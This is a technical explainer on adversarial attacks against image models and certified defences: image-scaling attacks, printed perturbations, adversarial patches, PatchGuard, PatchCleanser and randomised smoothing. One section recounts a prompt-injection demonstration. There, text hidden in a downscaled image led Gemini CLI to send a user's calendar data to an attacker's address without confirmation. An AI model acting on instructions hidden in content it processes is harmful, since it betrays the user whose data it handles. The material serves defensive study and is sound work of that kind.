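Pillow widens its sampling window as the downscaling ratio grows, except with nearest-neighbour scaling. OpenCV and TensorFlow keep the bilinear and bicubic windows fixed, so an attacker can leave more pixels unused by uploading a larger image.

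The shrunken image must resemble the attacker's chosen target, while the large image must still resemble the innocent source. The attack, as usually formulated, also keeps every pixel value within the valid range, just as PGD does. The attacker needs to know the resizing method and the output size, but nothing about the model's weights or training data. If the target is a clear photograph of a wolf, a good model will label it "wolf". Adversarial training does not help, since the model has correctly labeled the picture it received.

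### Tests on frameworks and cloud services

*Seeing is Not Believing* (Xiao, Chen and colleagues, 2019) introduced the attack. Its first example was a 672-by-224-pixel picture of a sheep that became a picture of a wolf when resized to 224 by 224. The attack worked against the default resizing methods of Caffe, TensorFlow and Torch. Developers cannot always avoid resizing by choosing their own camera. NVIDIA's sample models for self-driving cars took 200-by-66-pixel images, and none of the cameras NVIDIA recommended for them produced that size.

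The researchers then attacked commercial image recognition services from Microsoft Azure, Baidu, Aliyun and Tencent without knowing how any of them resized images. They considered 100 output sizes, two libraries and three resizing methods, or 600 combinations. Each test image covered four combinations, so 150 uploads were enough to try them all. The search took a few minutes at most.

The main test used 935 photographs in 17 categories, none of them sheep or similar animals, with the same picture of a sheep hidden in each. Baidu, Aliyun and Tencent gave "sheep" or "goat" as the most confident answer for all 935. Azure returns descriptive tags instead of a single label, and it tagged more than 60% of the images "sheep" with a confidence above 0.9. Because the hidden picture was always the same, the test is weak evidence of how well others would work.

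Xiao and colleagues reported the problem to the four companies. When the paper appeared, Baidu, Aliyun and Tencent had confirmed it and were working on a fix. Microsoft had acknowledged it and was discussing solutions. These results are seven years old, and the services may have changed their resizing since.

Some target images are hard to hide in some source images. A dark target inside a white source leaves visible dots, and a source only slightly larger than the model's input has too few pixels that resizing ignores. Cropping, blurring or rotating an upload before resizing can also stop the attack, though Xiao and colleagues note that an attacker who knows about these steps can often compensate for them.

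### Resizing methods that resist the attack

Quiring and colleagues tested the attack on 600 ImageNet photographs with VGG19, which takes 224 by 224 pixel images. They measured separately whether the model's answer matched the hidden picture and whether people noticed anything. The attack succeeded on the first measure against nearest-neighbour, bilinear and bicubic resizing in all three libraries. Its success rate was lowest against Pillow's bilinear method, at 87%, because the attack found no solution for some pairs of pictures.

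For the second measure, 36 people looked at attack images and said which objects they could see. With OpenCV and TensorFlow, they missed most of the hidden pictures once the scaling ratio exceeded 5. With Pillow's bilinear and bicubic methods, they always spotted the hidden picture, because those methods use wide windows that force the attacker to alter many pixels.

The scaling attack is worth the trouble only when a person will see the large image and trust it, so a resizing method that makes the hidden picture visible removes the attack's advantage. In an automated service where nobody looks at the uploads, an attacker has no need to hide the picture and can simply upload a picture of a wolf.

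Area scaling gives every pixel in the window equal weight and leaves no gaps. Quiring and colleagues recommend it as a strong protection, but it has to read every pixel and can blur details that the model needs. It also dilutes the attacker's pixels without removing them, so traces can remain in the small image. In the team's tests, these traces were not enough to make the model give the attacker's label, but it did not always give the correct one.

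They propose a filter that runs before resizing to recover the original content. It finds the pixels that the resizing method will use and replaces each with the median of the surrounding pixels, excluding others that the method will use. Each side of the window is twice the scaling ratio, and an attacker has to change about half the pixels in the window to control the median. For a square photograph of 3,024 pixels a side and bilinear resizing, the filter reads about 200,000 windows of 27 by 27 pixels, or about 146 million values per colour channel. A faster version uses a random pixel from each window instead of the median, but lowers image quality somewhat.

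Quiring and colleagues report that the filter also withstood attackers who knew about it. *Rethinking Image-Scaling Attacks* found most such defences ineffective against its label-only attack, but the two kinds of attack have different goals. Hiding a complete second picture requires control over nearly everything the model receives, whereas an adversarial example needs only a small perturbation to survive the resizing. Proper averaging can therefore prevent a hidden picture and still let an adversarial example through.

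*Downscaling Attack and Defense* (2020) reached a similar conclusion about averaging. Turning on antialiasing, which widens the window, stopped every attack in the paper and reduced performance by a couple of percent. A service whose model was trained on images resized with Pillow's bilinear method already has this protection. If the model was trained with OpenCV's bilinear method, switching to area scaling creates one of the training-deployment mismatches described earlier, so the engineers should measure accuracy before and after.

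Library defaults change between versions, and how many pixels a scaling method averages is not clear from its name. A simple test is to shrink an image of random black and white pixels to an eighth of its side length. A method that averages every pixel in each 8×8 block gives a nearly even grey, with a standard deviation of about 16 levels. The standard deviation is about 64 for a method that averages only four pixels and 127.5 for nearest neighbour.

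Another option is to detect image-scaling attacks. Quiring, Müller and Rieck (2023) report in *On the Detection of Image-Scaling Attacks in Machine Learning* that they could reliably detect attacks that replace the whole picture, even when the attacker adapted to the detector, and that detection still worked well when the attack changed only small parts. An upload service can reject a flagged image and ask for another, but a system that must act on every image needs a safe resizing method.

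### Hidden instructions in AI assistants

Newer models often accept images of various sizes, but the software around them may still shrink large images, so scaling attacks remain possible. In August 2025, Trail of Bits' *Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems* demonstrated this with text that was invisible at full resolution but readable after downscaling. The security firm used the method for prompt injection, in which an attacker places instructions in material that an AI assistant processes and the assistant follows them as if they came from the user.

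Trail of Bits demonstrated the attack on these systems:

- Gemini CLI, Google's command-line assistant
- Vertex AI Studio with a Gemini model
- Gemini's web interface
- Gemini's API, reached through a separate command-line tool called llm
- Google Assistant on an Android phone
- Genspark, an AI product from another company

The most serious demonstration used Gemini CLI with Zapier, a service that lets an assistant operate other applications. When a user supplied a harmless-looking image, the assistant sent data from the user's Google Calendar to the attacker's email address without asking for confirmation. The user could not have noticed the hidden text, because the command line showed no preview. Vertex AI Studio did show the image, but at full resolution, where the text did not appear.

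Two separate faults made the theft possible. Resizing turned a harmless picture into one with instructions, and the assistant had permission to act on them. Trail of Bits had used the default configuration for Zapier's connection, which marks the connection as trusted in Gemini CLI's settings, so Gemini CLI approved every action automatically.

Google's response is known only second-hand, through AllMind AI, a site that summarises news for investors. According to AllMind AI, Google acknowledged the research but did not consider it a vulnerability in the default configuration, because the risk depends on a user disabling safeguards. If this summary is accurate, Google's response is compatible with Trail of Bits' account, because a user who follows Zapier's standard setup may disable the safeguard without realising it. The objection also concerns only the theft of data, not the finding that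 the user and the model received different pictures.

Trail of Bits does not report success rates or how many attempts each system took. Its researchers first had to identify each system's resizing method by sending test patterns, and each method needed its own attack. The results show that the attack was possible on the named systems at the time, but not how likely an image made for one of them would be to work on another.

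### Limits on dimensions and previews

Trail of Bits' first recommendation is to avoid downscaling and limit upload dimensions. A limit chosen to prevent memory exhaustion is far too high for this purpose. The plant service accepts up to 25 million pixels, so a square upload can measure 5,000 pixels a side. At that size the scaling ratio is about 22, and bilinear resizing with a two-pixel window uses at most 0.8% of the image's pixels.

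A limit of 448 pixels a side would keep the ratio at 2 or below. At a ratio of 5, most participants in the study by Quiring and colleagues noticed nothing. But the server would then have to refuse ordinary phone photographs. The service's app could shrink them with proper averaging before uploading them. Attackers could bypass the app, but the server would still refuse their large images. For fixed equipment such as an industrial camera, Xiao and colleagues suggest accepting only images that already have the model's input size, but they consider this impractical for most internet services.

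Trail of Bits also recommends showing the user the image that the model receives, including in command-line tools and APIs. With this preview, someone who passes a stranger's picture to an assistant can notice the unexpected text and stop. The preview does not help when the attacker is the one uploading the picture, for instance to get a banned image past a content filter. In that case, the human moderator needs to see both the original and the shrunken version.

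Trail of Bits advises against relying on the least vulnerable resizing algorithm. This does not directly conflict with the case for area scaling, because the firm built its attacks for nearest-neighbour, bilinear and bicubic resizing and reports no test of area scaling. But averaging pixels cannot make an image trustworthy, because the model can still read small or faint text that a person overlooks, even after good resizing.

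For that reason, Trail of Bits considers limits on the assistant's actions the strongest defence. Text inside an image should not be able to start a sensitive action unless the user explicitly confirms it. Google lists user confirmation among its general defences against prompt injection in Workspace, along with cleaning up web addresses and restricting which tools an assistant may use in sequence.

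### Printed images in front of a camera

A camera turns light into whole numbers between 0 and 255 and records anything too bright as 255. Every photograph therefore passes a range check, whether it shows a leaf or a printed adversarial pattern.

Printing and photographing can still damage a perturbation, because paper, ink, lighting and the lens all alter the colours slightly. To measure how much survives, Kurakin and colleagues printed clean and altered ImageNet photographs on an office printer at 600 dots per inch, then photographed the pages with a Nexus 5x phone, held roughly straight, in normal indoor light. Software used codes in the corners of each page to straighten the photo and cut out the pictures, which the Inception v3 network then classified. Each setting used 102 randomly chosen images.

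| Attack and budget in levels | Unaltered image, photographed | Altered image, as a file | Altered image, photographed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single step, 16 | 79.8% | 36.3% | 36.4% |
| Single step, 8 | 70.6% | 30.4% | 49.0% |
| Iterative, 16 | 72.9% | 28.4% | 49.0% |
| Iterative, 8 | 72.5% | 26.5% | 51.0% |
| Towards the least likely label, 16 | 71.1% | 1.0% | 60.0% |
| Towards the least likely label, 8 | 76.5% | 0.0% | 69.6% |

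The figures are the network's accuracy. Each is based on about 100 images and has an uncertainty of up to 10 percentage points, so small differences between rows may be due to chance.

The single-step attack, the simplest one tested, kept the most of its effect when the images were printed and photographed. With a budget of 16 levels, it worked as well on the photographs as on the image files. The iterative attack towards the least likely label reduced accuracy to almost nothing on the files, but lost most of its effect in the photographs. Kurakin and colleagues suggest that iterative attacks rely on finer patterns, which printing and photographing are more likely to destroy. They also estimate that an attacker using the single-step method could expect about two thirds of the printed images to get a wrong label. The estimate is correct, but the network also mislabelled about a fifth of the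 photographs of unaltered images, so the attack accounts for 43 percentage points of the error.

A real attacker can choose which picture to print, so in a second test the researchers kept only images that the network labelled correctly before the attack and wrongly, with a confidence of at least 0.8, after it. Only 5.1% of the single-step images at 16 levels returned to the correct label once photographed. For the two iterative attacks at the same budget, selecting images this way instead raised accuracy, to 60.0% and 87.5%. High confidence on the digital file apparently indicated a finely tuned perturbation that printing would disrupt.

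None of these attacks accounted for the camera, so the experiment tested only oblivious attacks. An attacker who uses EOT to average over changes in lighting, angle and blur should do better, and Kurakin and colleagues describe their results as a lower bound. In a separate test on 1,000 files, changes in brightness and contrast undid less than 5% of the single-step and ordinary iterative attacks, while blur, noise or JPEG compression undid up to 80% or 90% of some iterative ones.

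They also showed printed images to a phone app that used a different network, and the app's answers changed from right to wrong. This was a demonstration without a success rate, but it shows that an attacker doesn't always need the weights of the model behind the camera.

### Adversarial patches

Outside a laboratory, an attacker can rarely cover a whole scene with a faint perturbation, but can change a small part of it, for example by putting a sticker on a road sign. Researchers therefore turned to adversarial patches, which change a small area as strongly as necessary. Kurakin and colleagues describe an early example from 2016 that fooled face recognition systems by changing only the frames of a pair of glasses.

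An adversarial patch can be conspicuous, so it is limited by its size rather than by how much it changes each pixel value. A patch of 50 by 50 pixels covers about 5% of a 224 by 224 image, and each value in it can be anything from 0 to 255, so clipping to that range does not change it. Some defences are proven to withstand patches up to a stated size.

NVIDIA's *Updating Classifier Evasion for Vision Language Models* applied both kinds of attack to PaliGemma 2, an open vision-language model from Google. When shown a red traffic light and asked "should I stop or go?", the model answered "stop". NVIDIA then used PGD with full access to the weights to alter the whole image. After 4 steps "stop" was still about 3.7 times as likely as "go", but by step 8 "go" was more likely, and after 20 steps it was roughly 3,400 times as likely as "stop".

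The same method made the model answer "eject". A traditional classifier with two labels could not have given that answer, but a vision-language model can return any word in its vocabulary. The surrounding software can catch this error by accepting only "stop" and "go", but that check cannot catch a wrong "go".

The researchers also confined the changes to a white square in the image, to imitate a sticker. The attack worked on the digital image, but NVIDIA calls such patches brittle and unlikely to succeed as physical stickers, because they must be positioned to the exact pixel and shadows or camera noise can make them fail. Using EOT to move, rotate and relight the patch while constructing it would make it more robust. NVIDIA reports results for only one scene and none for a printed patch, so the test does not measure the risk to a vehicle.

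Software that works from screenshots is more exposed to this kind of patch. An advertiser who controls a banner on a web page controls part of the image that a computer-use agent receives, and no camera noise, shadow or viewing angle distorts it. Scrolling or resizing the window can still move the banner, but the attacker can plan for these more easily than for weather.

### How often such attacks happen

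These tests measure how often an attack works when researchers carry it out, not how often criminals attempt it. Xiao and colleagues warned that scaling attacks could hide wrongly labelled pictures in public training data, but said they had no evidence that anyone had done this. Trail of Bits calls the attack widespread, meaning that many systems are vulnerable to it.

The absence of known cases is weak evidence that attacks are rare, because successful ones can be hard to notice. An engineer who reviews a wrong answer sees a harmless-looking picture if the service stored only the original upload, or a wolf correctly labelled "wolf" if it stored only the shrunken copy. A service that keeps both can compare them, or shrink each original again with area scaling and look for large differences. Ordinary photographs with fine patterns, such as leaf veins, will also produce some large differences,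 so a person has to inspect the flagged images before anyone can estimate how common attacks are.

An attack through a camera leaves no second version of the image to compare, because the printed pattern is part of the scene. In the logs, the wrong answer looks the same as an ordinary mistake. An operator can keep the frames from before and after each unexpected decision and have someone examine them for unusual stickers or prints, but this finds only attacks whose effects somebody noticed.

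## Methods with a proof: bounding influence instead of pixel values

Some defences come with a certificate, a proof that no change within a stated limit can alter the model's label for a particular image. The limit may be a patch of a given size or a maximum change to each pixel value. Because the proof covers every such change, it holds even if the attacker knows the defence and the model's weights. Clipping pixel values can't provide such a proof because it leaves changes within the valid range intact. Clipping values inside the network can help provide one only if the network also limits how many of those values an attacker can change.

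### Bounded activations

The usual activation function, ReLU, has no upper limit. Zantedeschi, Nicolae and Rawat (2017), in *Efficient Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks*, replaced it with

*f*(*x*) = min(max(*x*, 0), *t*),

which clips the output of each neuron to the range from 0 to *t*. They reasoned that a small perturbation grows from layer to layer and that an upper limit would stop the growth. They also trained the network on copies of the images with random noise added.

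Their mathematical argument is that bounded activations limit the change in the network's output to *t*‖**1**‖, whatever the weights, where **1** is a vector of ones with one entry per class. That limit is too loose to be useful. With ten classes and *t* = 1, the setting in their experiments, it allows the output to move by √10, or about 3.16. Moving all the probability from the right class to a wrong one, the largest possible change, moves the output by only √2, or about 1.41, so any network that outputs probabilities stays within the limit without clipping.

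The experiments looked more promising. On MNIST, the defense raised the average single-step perturbation needed to change the label from 0.202 to 0.471 of the image's Euclidean length, but training with noise alone raised it to 0.440. For Carlini and Wagner's stronger attack, Zantedeschi and colleagues reported accuracy only on images built against a different, undefended network. On CIFAR-10, the fully defended network did worse than the undefended one in three of five such transfer tests.

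In the same year, Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *MagNet and "Efficient Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks" are Not Robust*, ran their attack directly on the defended network. They could not obtain the original code, so they rebuilt the defence from its description. The attack succeeded on every image, with these average Euclidean lengths:

| Network | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 2.04 | 0.56 |
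| Bounded activations | 2.14 | 0.58 |
| Training with noise | 2.66 | 0.66 |
| Both | 2.58 | 0.67 |

Bounded activations alone made the attacker's perturbation about 5% longer on MNIST and 4% longer on CIFAR-10. A neuron whose output is capped at 1 can still move from 0 to 1, and the attacker can influence thousands of neurons at once.

### Counting the regions a patch can reach

A certificate against patches needs a limit on how many internal values the patch can affect. The part of the image that influences one such value is its receptive field. In ResNet-50 the receptive field measures 483 by 483 pixels, larger than the 224 by 224 image, so even a small patch can affect most of the values in the last layer. In *PatchGuard*, Xiang, Bhagoji and colleagues (2020) found that a patch covering 3% of the pixels made ResNet-50 wrong on 99.9% of the ImageNet photographs they tested.

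BagNet, a variant of ResNet-50, replaces many of the 3 by 3 filters with 1 by 1 filters. In the version that Xiang and colleagues mainly used, each value depends on only 17 by 17 pixels. The network in effect classifies 26 by 26 overlapping regions separately and averages the results. If a patch has side *p*, the receptive field has side *r* and neighbouring fields start *s* pixels apart, the patch can reach at most

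⌈(*p* + *r* − 1)/*s*⌉

regions in each direction, where the brackets mean rounding up. A 32-pixel patch covers about 2% of the image. With fields 8 pixels apart, it reaches at most 6 by 6, or 36 of the 676 regions.

One of those 36 regions could still decide the result by giving a wrong class an enormous score. Clipped BagNet, an earlier defence, limits what each region can contribute. If a patch can touch *k* regions and each contributes between 0 and 1 to any class score, the attacker can lower the leading class's score by at most *k* and raise another's by at most *k*, so they cannot overturn a lead of more than 2*k*.

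Suppose the plant classifier uses 100 regions, of which a patch can touch 9. A photograph scores 58 for oak and 35 for maple. The worst possible patch changes the scores to 49 and 44, so oak still wins. With scores of 52 and 38, the worst case is 43 and 47, so the service can't issue a certificate. An attack may still not exist, because the worst case assumes that all nine regions originally gave oak 1 and maple 0.

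Clipped BagNet uses a slightly different rule. It squeezes each region's contribution to between −1 and 1 and counts the lead only in regions the patch cannot reach. Each of the *k* regions the patch can reach can then favour the wrong class by at most 2, so the threshold is again 2*k*.

The proof covers one patch up to the assumed size. Two such patches can reach twice as many regions, so the lead would have to exceed 4*k*. A faint perturbation over the whole image reaches every region, and the certificate does not apply to it.

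### Discarding the strongest evidence

PatchGuard needs a smaller lead because it also uses the fact that the affected regions lie next to each other:

1. For each class, replace negative contributions with 0.
2. Find the block of regions that gives the class the most evidence, using a block as large as a patch can reach.
3. Remove that block from the class's total.
4. Return the class with the highest remaining total.

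Suppose maple has 30 points of evidence outside the patch. If the attacker adds 1,000 points inside it, step 3 removes them and leaves 30. If the attacker adds only 5 and a block outside the patch has 6 of the original 30, step 3 removes that block instead and leaves 29. Partial overlap between the two blocks doesn't help the attacker either, so maple never ends above 30.

Oak starts with 58 points. The patch can erase the 8 points in its own block, and step 3 then removes oak's strongest remaining block, which holds, say, 7 points. Oak keeps 43 and wins. To certify the photograph, the software repeats this comparison for every patch position and every other class.

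Step 1 stops the attacker from giving oak a huge negative score inside the patch, which a search for the highest-scoring block would miss. Positive scores need no upper limit because step 3 deals with them.

PatchGuard takes 16.6 milliseconds per image, compared with 11.8 for ResNet-50, and is much less accurate on ImageNet. With settings for a 2% patch, it labels 54.6% of clean ImageNet photographs correctly, compared with 76.1% for ResNet-50. On ImageNette, a subset with ten classes, it still reaches 95.0%. *DetectorGuard* (2021) reports that PatchGuard's masking has only limited robustness against several patches.

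### Masking the image itself

PatchCleanser, a later defence, avoids most of the accuracy loss by using an ordinary classifier and covering parts of the image with masks, chosen so that at least one completely covers any patch of the assumed size. If the model labels a clean image correctly under every pair of masks, PatchCleanser can recover that label after an attack. The model gives the right label when a mask hides the patch, and adding a second mask does not change it. If the first mask leaves the patch visible, the model may give a wrong label, but that label changes back when a second mask covers the patch.

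Checking every pair takes many runs of the model. A set of 36 masks has 630 different pairs.

*CertMask* (Lyu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) proposes a single round of masking in which several masks cover each possible patch. The table compares certified accuracy, the share of test images for which a defence returns the correct label and proves that no patch of the stated size can change it. All figures are for ImageNet and a patch covering 2% of the image. The last two defences use a vision transformer, which is 84.8% accurate without a defence.

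| Defence | Accuracy on clean images | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Clipped BagNet | 49.5% | 7.1% |
| PatchGuard | 54.6% | 26.0% |
| PatchCleanser | 83.9% | 62.1% |
| CertMask | 84.5% | 75.5% (claimed) |

CertMask's figure should be treated with caution because its theorems prove that enough masks cover the patch, but not that the voting rule then returns the right label. In the main experiments, six masks cover each patch position. If the masked copies disagree, the rule returns a class that appears exactly six times, or the most common class if there is none. An attacker could try to leave a seventh copy with the correct label and give all the remaining copies the same wrong one. The correct class would then appear seven times, so the rule would return the wrong class as the most common.

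The claimed reduction in computation also depends on the settings. The formula from Lyu and colleagues gives 42 × 28 = 1,176 masked copies for a 32-pixel patch and a 48-pixel mask, more than the 630 pairs in the example above. PatchCleanser's 62.1% is the safer figure to rely on.

A service that can refuse an image may get a weaker guarantee for more images, namely that a patch either fails to change the prediction or triggers a warning. *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems* (2025) reports certified accuracy of 70.1% with a vision transformer and 73.6% with a ResNet, also for a 2% patch on ImageNet. The best earlier detectors in its comparison reached 64.9% and 57.8%. An attacker can still trigger warnings on purpose, which matters for a vehicle that cannot operate without a prediction.

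### Certifying an image that may already carry a patch

Researchers calculate certified accuracy from clean test images with known labels. A live service receives only the upload, which may already contain a patch. To certify the upload, the service has to show that the model gives the same label to every image that differs from the upload by one patch. If the upload was patched, the original is one of those images, so a certified upload gets the same label as the original.

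Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2026) prove in *MRCert* that the existing two-mask certificate always fails on an upload containing a patch that fools the underlying model. The certificate requires the model to give the same label to the unmasked upload and all its masked versions, but the mask that hides the patch restores the original label.

Zhou and colleagues' method treats clean and patched uploads differently. If labels disagree under two masks, it looks for one mask after which any two further masks leave the label unchanged, and returns that label. It certifies the label only if it stays unchanged under three further masks. They report 35.1% certified accuracy for patched ImageNet images with 16-pixel patches, which cover about 0.5% of a 224 by 224 image. Checking all combinations could take a lot of computation, since 36 masks form 58,905 sets of four.

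### Accepting an image only if its label is stable

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2020) use robustness as a validation test in *Input Validation for Neural Networks via Runtime Local Robustness Verification*. The robustness radius of an image is the largest *δ* for which the model gives the same label to every image whose pixel values each differ from the original's by at most *δ*. The service rejects an upload if it can't prove that the radius is above a chosen threshold.

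A verifier can prove that small pixel changes won't change the label, without trying each nearby image. The simplest version replaces every pixel value with an interval and calculates an interval of possible results at each step of the model's computation. If one input lies between 0.49 and 0.51 and another between 0.39 and 0.41, three times the first minus twice the second must lie between 0.65 and 0.75. If the lowest possible score for the winning class is still above the highest possible score for every other class, the label can't change. The intervals may be wider than necessary, so this method sometimes fails to prove that a label is stable when it is.

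Exact verification took 11 seconds per check on a network with only 100 neurons. Approximate verification took about a quarter of a second on a small convolutional MNIST network with 98.62% accuracy. The table shows how many of 100 random images of each type the test rejected on that network.

| Threshold, in pixel levels | Correctly labelled | Unaltered but mislabelled | Single-step attack, budget 0.1 | Carlini and Wagner's attack | HopSkipJump |
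|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 29% | 38% | 79% | 100% |
| 2.6 | 4% | 80% | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| 4.1 | 28% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

At the middle threshold, the guarantee covers only images within 2.6 levels of the upload. The single-step attack changed values by up to 25.5 levels, so the original can lie far outside that range. To guarantee that an accepted upload has the same label as the original, the threshold would have to be at least as large as the largest change the attacker can make. Correctly labelled images on this network had an average verified radius of about 4.5 levels, so a threshold of 25.5 would reject almost all of them.

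Below that threshold, the test detects attacks that stop just after the label changes, but an adaptive attacker can continue until the wrong label is stable too. Liu and colleagues believe images with a stable wrong label are hard to find on an accurate network, but they did not test an attack designed to produce them. Their results give some reason for concern, since at a threshold of 1.5 levels the test rejected 79% of single-step images with a budget of 0.05 but only 59% of those with a budget of 0.1.

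As a further safeguard, they propose checking whether the radii of recent uploads follow a normal distribution. In nine of their 34 networks, however, the radii were not normally distributed even for correctly labelled images.

The method did much worse on CIFAR-10. For a network with 73.66% accuracy, correctly labelled images and single-step adversarial images had the same average verified radius, 0.0017, or about 0.4 of a pixel level. No other 8-bit image lies that close, so a certificate with this radius covers only the uploaded image. Each check took 1.68 seconds, and the verifiers of the time could not handle the more accurate CIFAR-10 networks.

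### Randomised smoothing and adversarial training

Randomised smoothing classifies many copies of an image with random noise and returns the most common label. If the top label has probability *p* under noise of strength *σ*, where *p* is above one half, it cannot change for any perturbation with a Euclidean length below

*σ*Φ⁻¹(*p*).

Here Φ⁻¹(*p*) is the number of standard deviations above the mean that a normally distributed value stays below with probability *p*. For *σ* = 0.25 and *p* = 0.9, the certified length is 0.32. A change of that length, spread evenly over the plant classifier's 150,528 values, moves each value by about 0.2 of a level. An attack that moves every value by 8 levels has a length of 12.2.

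The service has to estimate *p* from samples, so the certificate has a small chance of being wrong. More samples allow a stronger claim. If 100 out of 100 noisy copies get the same label, the service can certify a length of about 0.38 with 99.9% confidence; if 1,000 out of 1,000 do, the length rises to about 0.62. Stronger noise can also increase the certified length, but it hides more of the photograph. Zhou and colleagues call the loss of clean accuracy on datasets such as ImageNet serious.

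Adversarial training normally provides no certificate, but it can offer useful resistance to perturbations across the whole image. In tests by Athalye and colleagues, an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model kept 47% accuracy under attacks with a perturbation budget of about 8/255. The extra computation is mainly in training, where a ten-step attack raises the number of gradient computations per step from one to roughly eleven. The finished model runs as fast as a normally trained one.

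Accuracy under attack is an upper bound on true robustness, because a better attack may lower it. Certified accuracy is a lower bound if the proof and the software are correct. RobustBench, a public ranking, tests models with a standard set of attacks, so its figures are easier to compare than those from separate papers. Results are still comparable only when they use the same dataset, measure of perturbation size and perturbation budget.

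### Certified and still wrong

A certificate compares the model's label for one image with its labels for other images, but does not check whether the label is correct. A model that labels every photograph "oak" is perfectly stable, but wrong whenever the photograph shows something else. Researchers can exclude such errors from certified accuracy because they know the correct labels of their test images, but a live service does not know the correct labels of the images it receives. In the MNIST test by Liu and colleagues, 20 of 100 mislabelled but unaltered images passed at the middle threshold.

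*Breaking certified defenses* (Ghiasi, Shafahi and Goldstein, 2020) showed that an attacker can deliberately make certified classifiers mislabel images and still issue robustness certificates for them. The proofs still hold, because an altered image can be farther from the original than the certified distance and also far from any image the classifier labels differently.

The certificate also starts from the array that reaches the model, so it gives no protection against image-scaling attacks.
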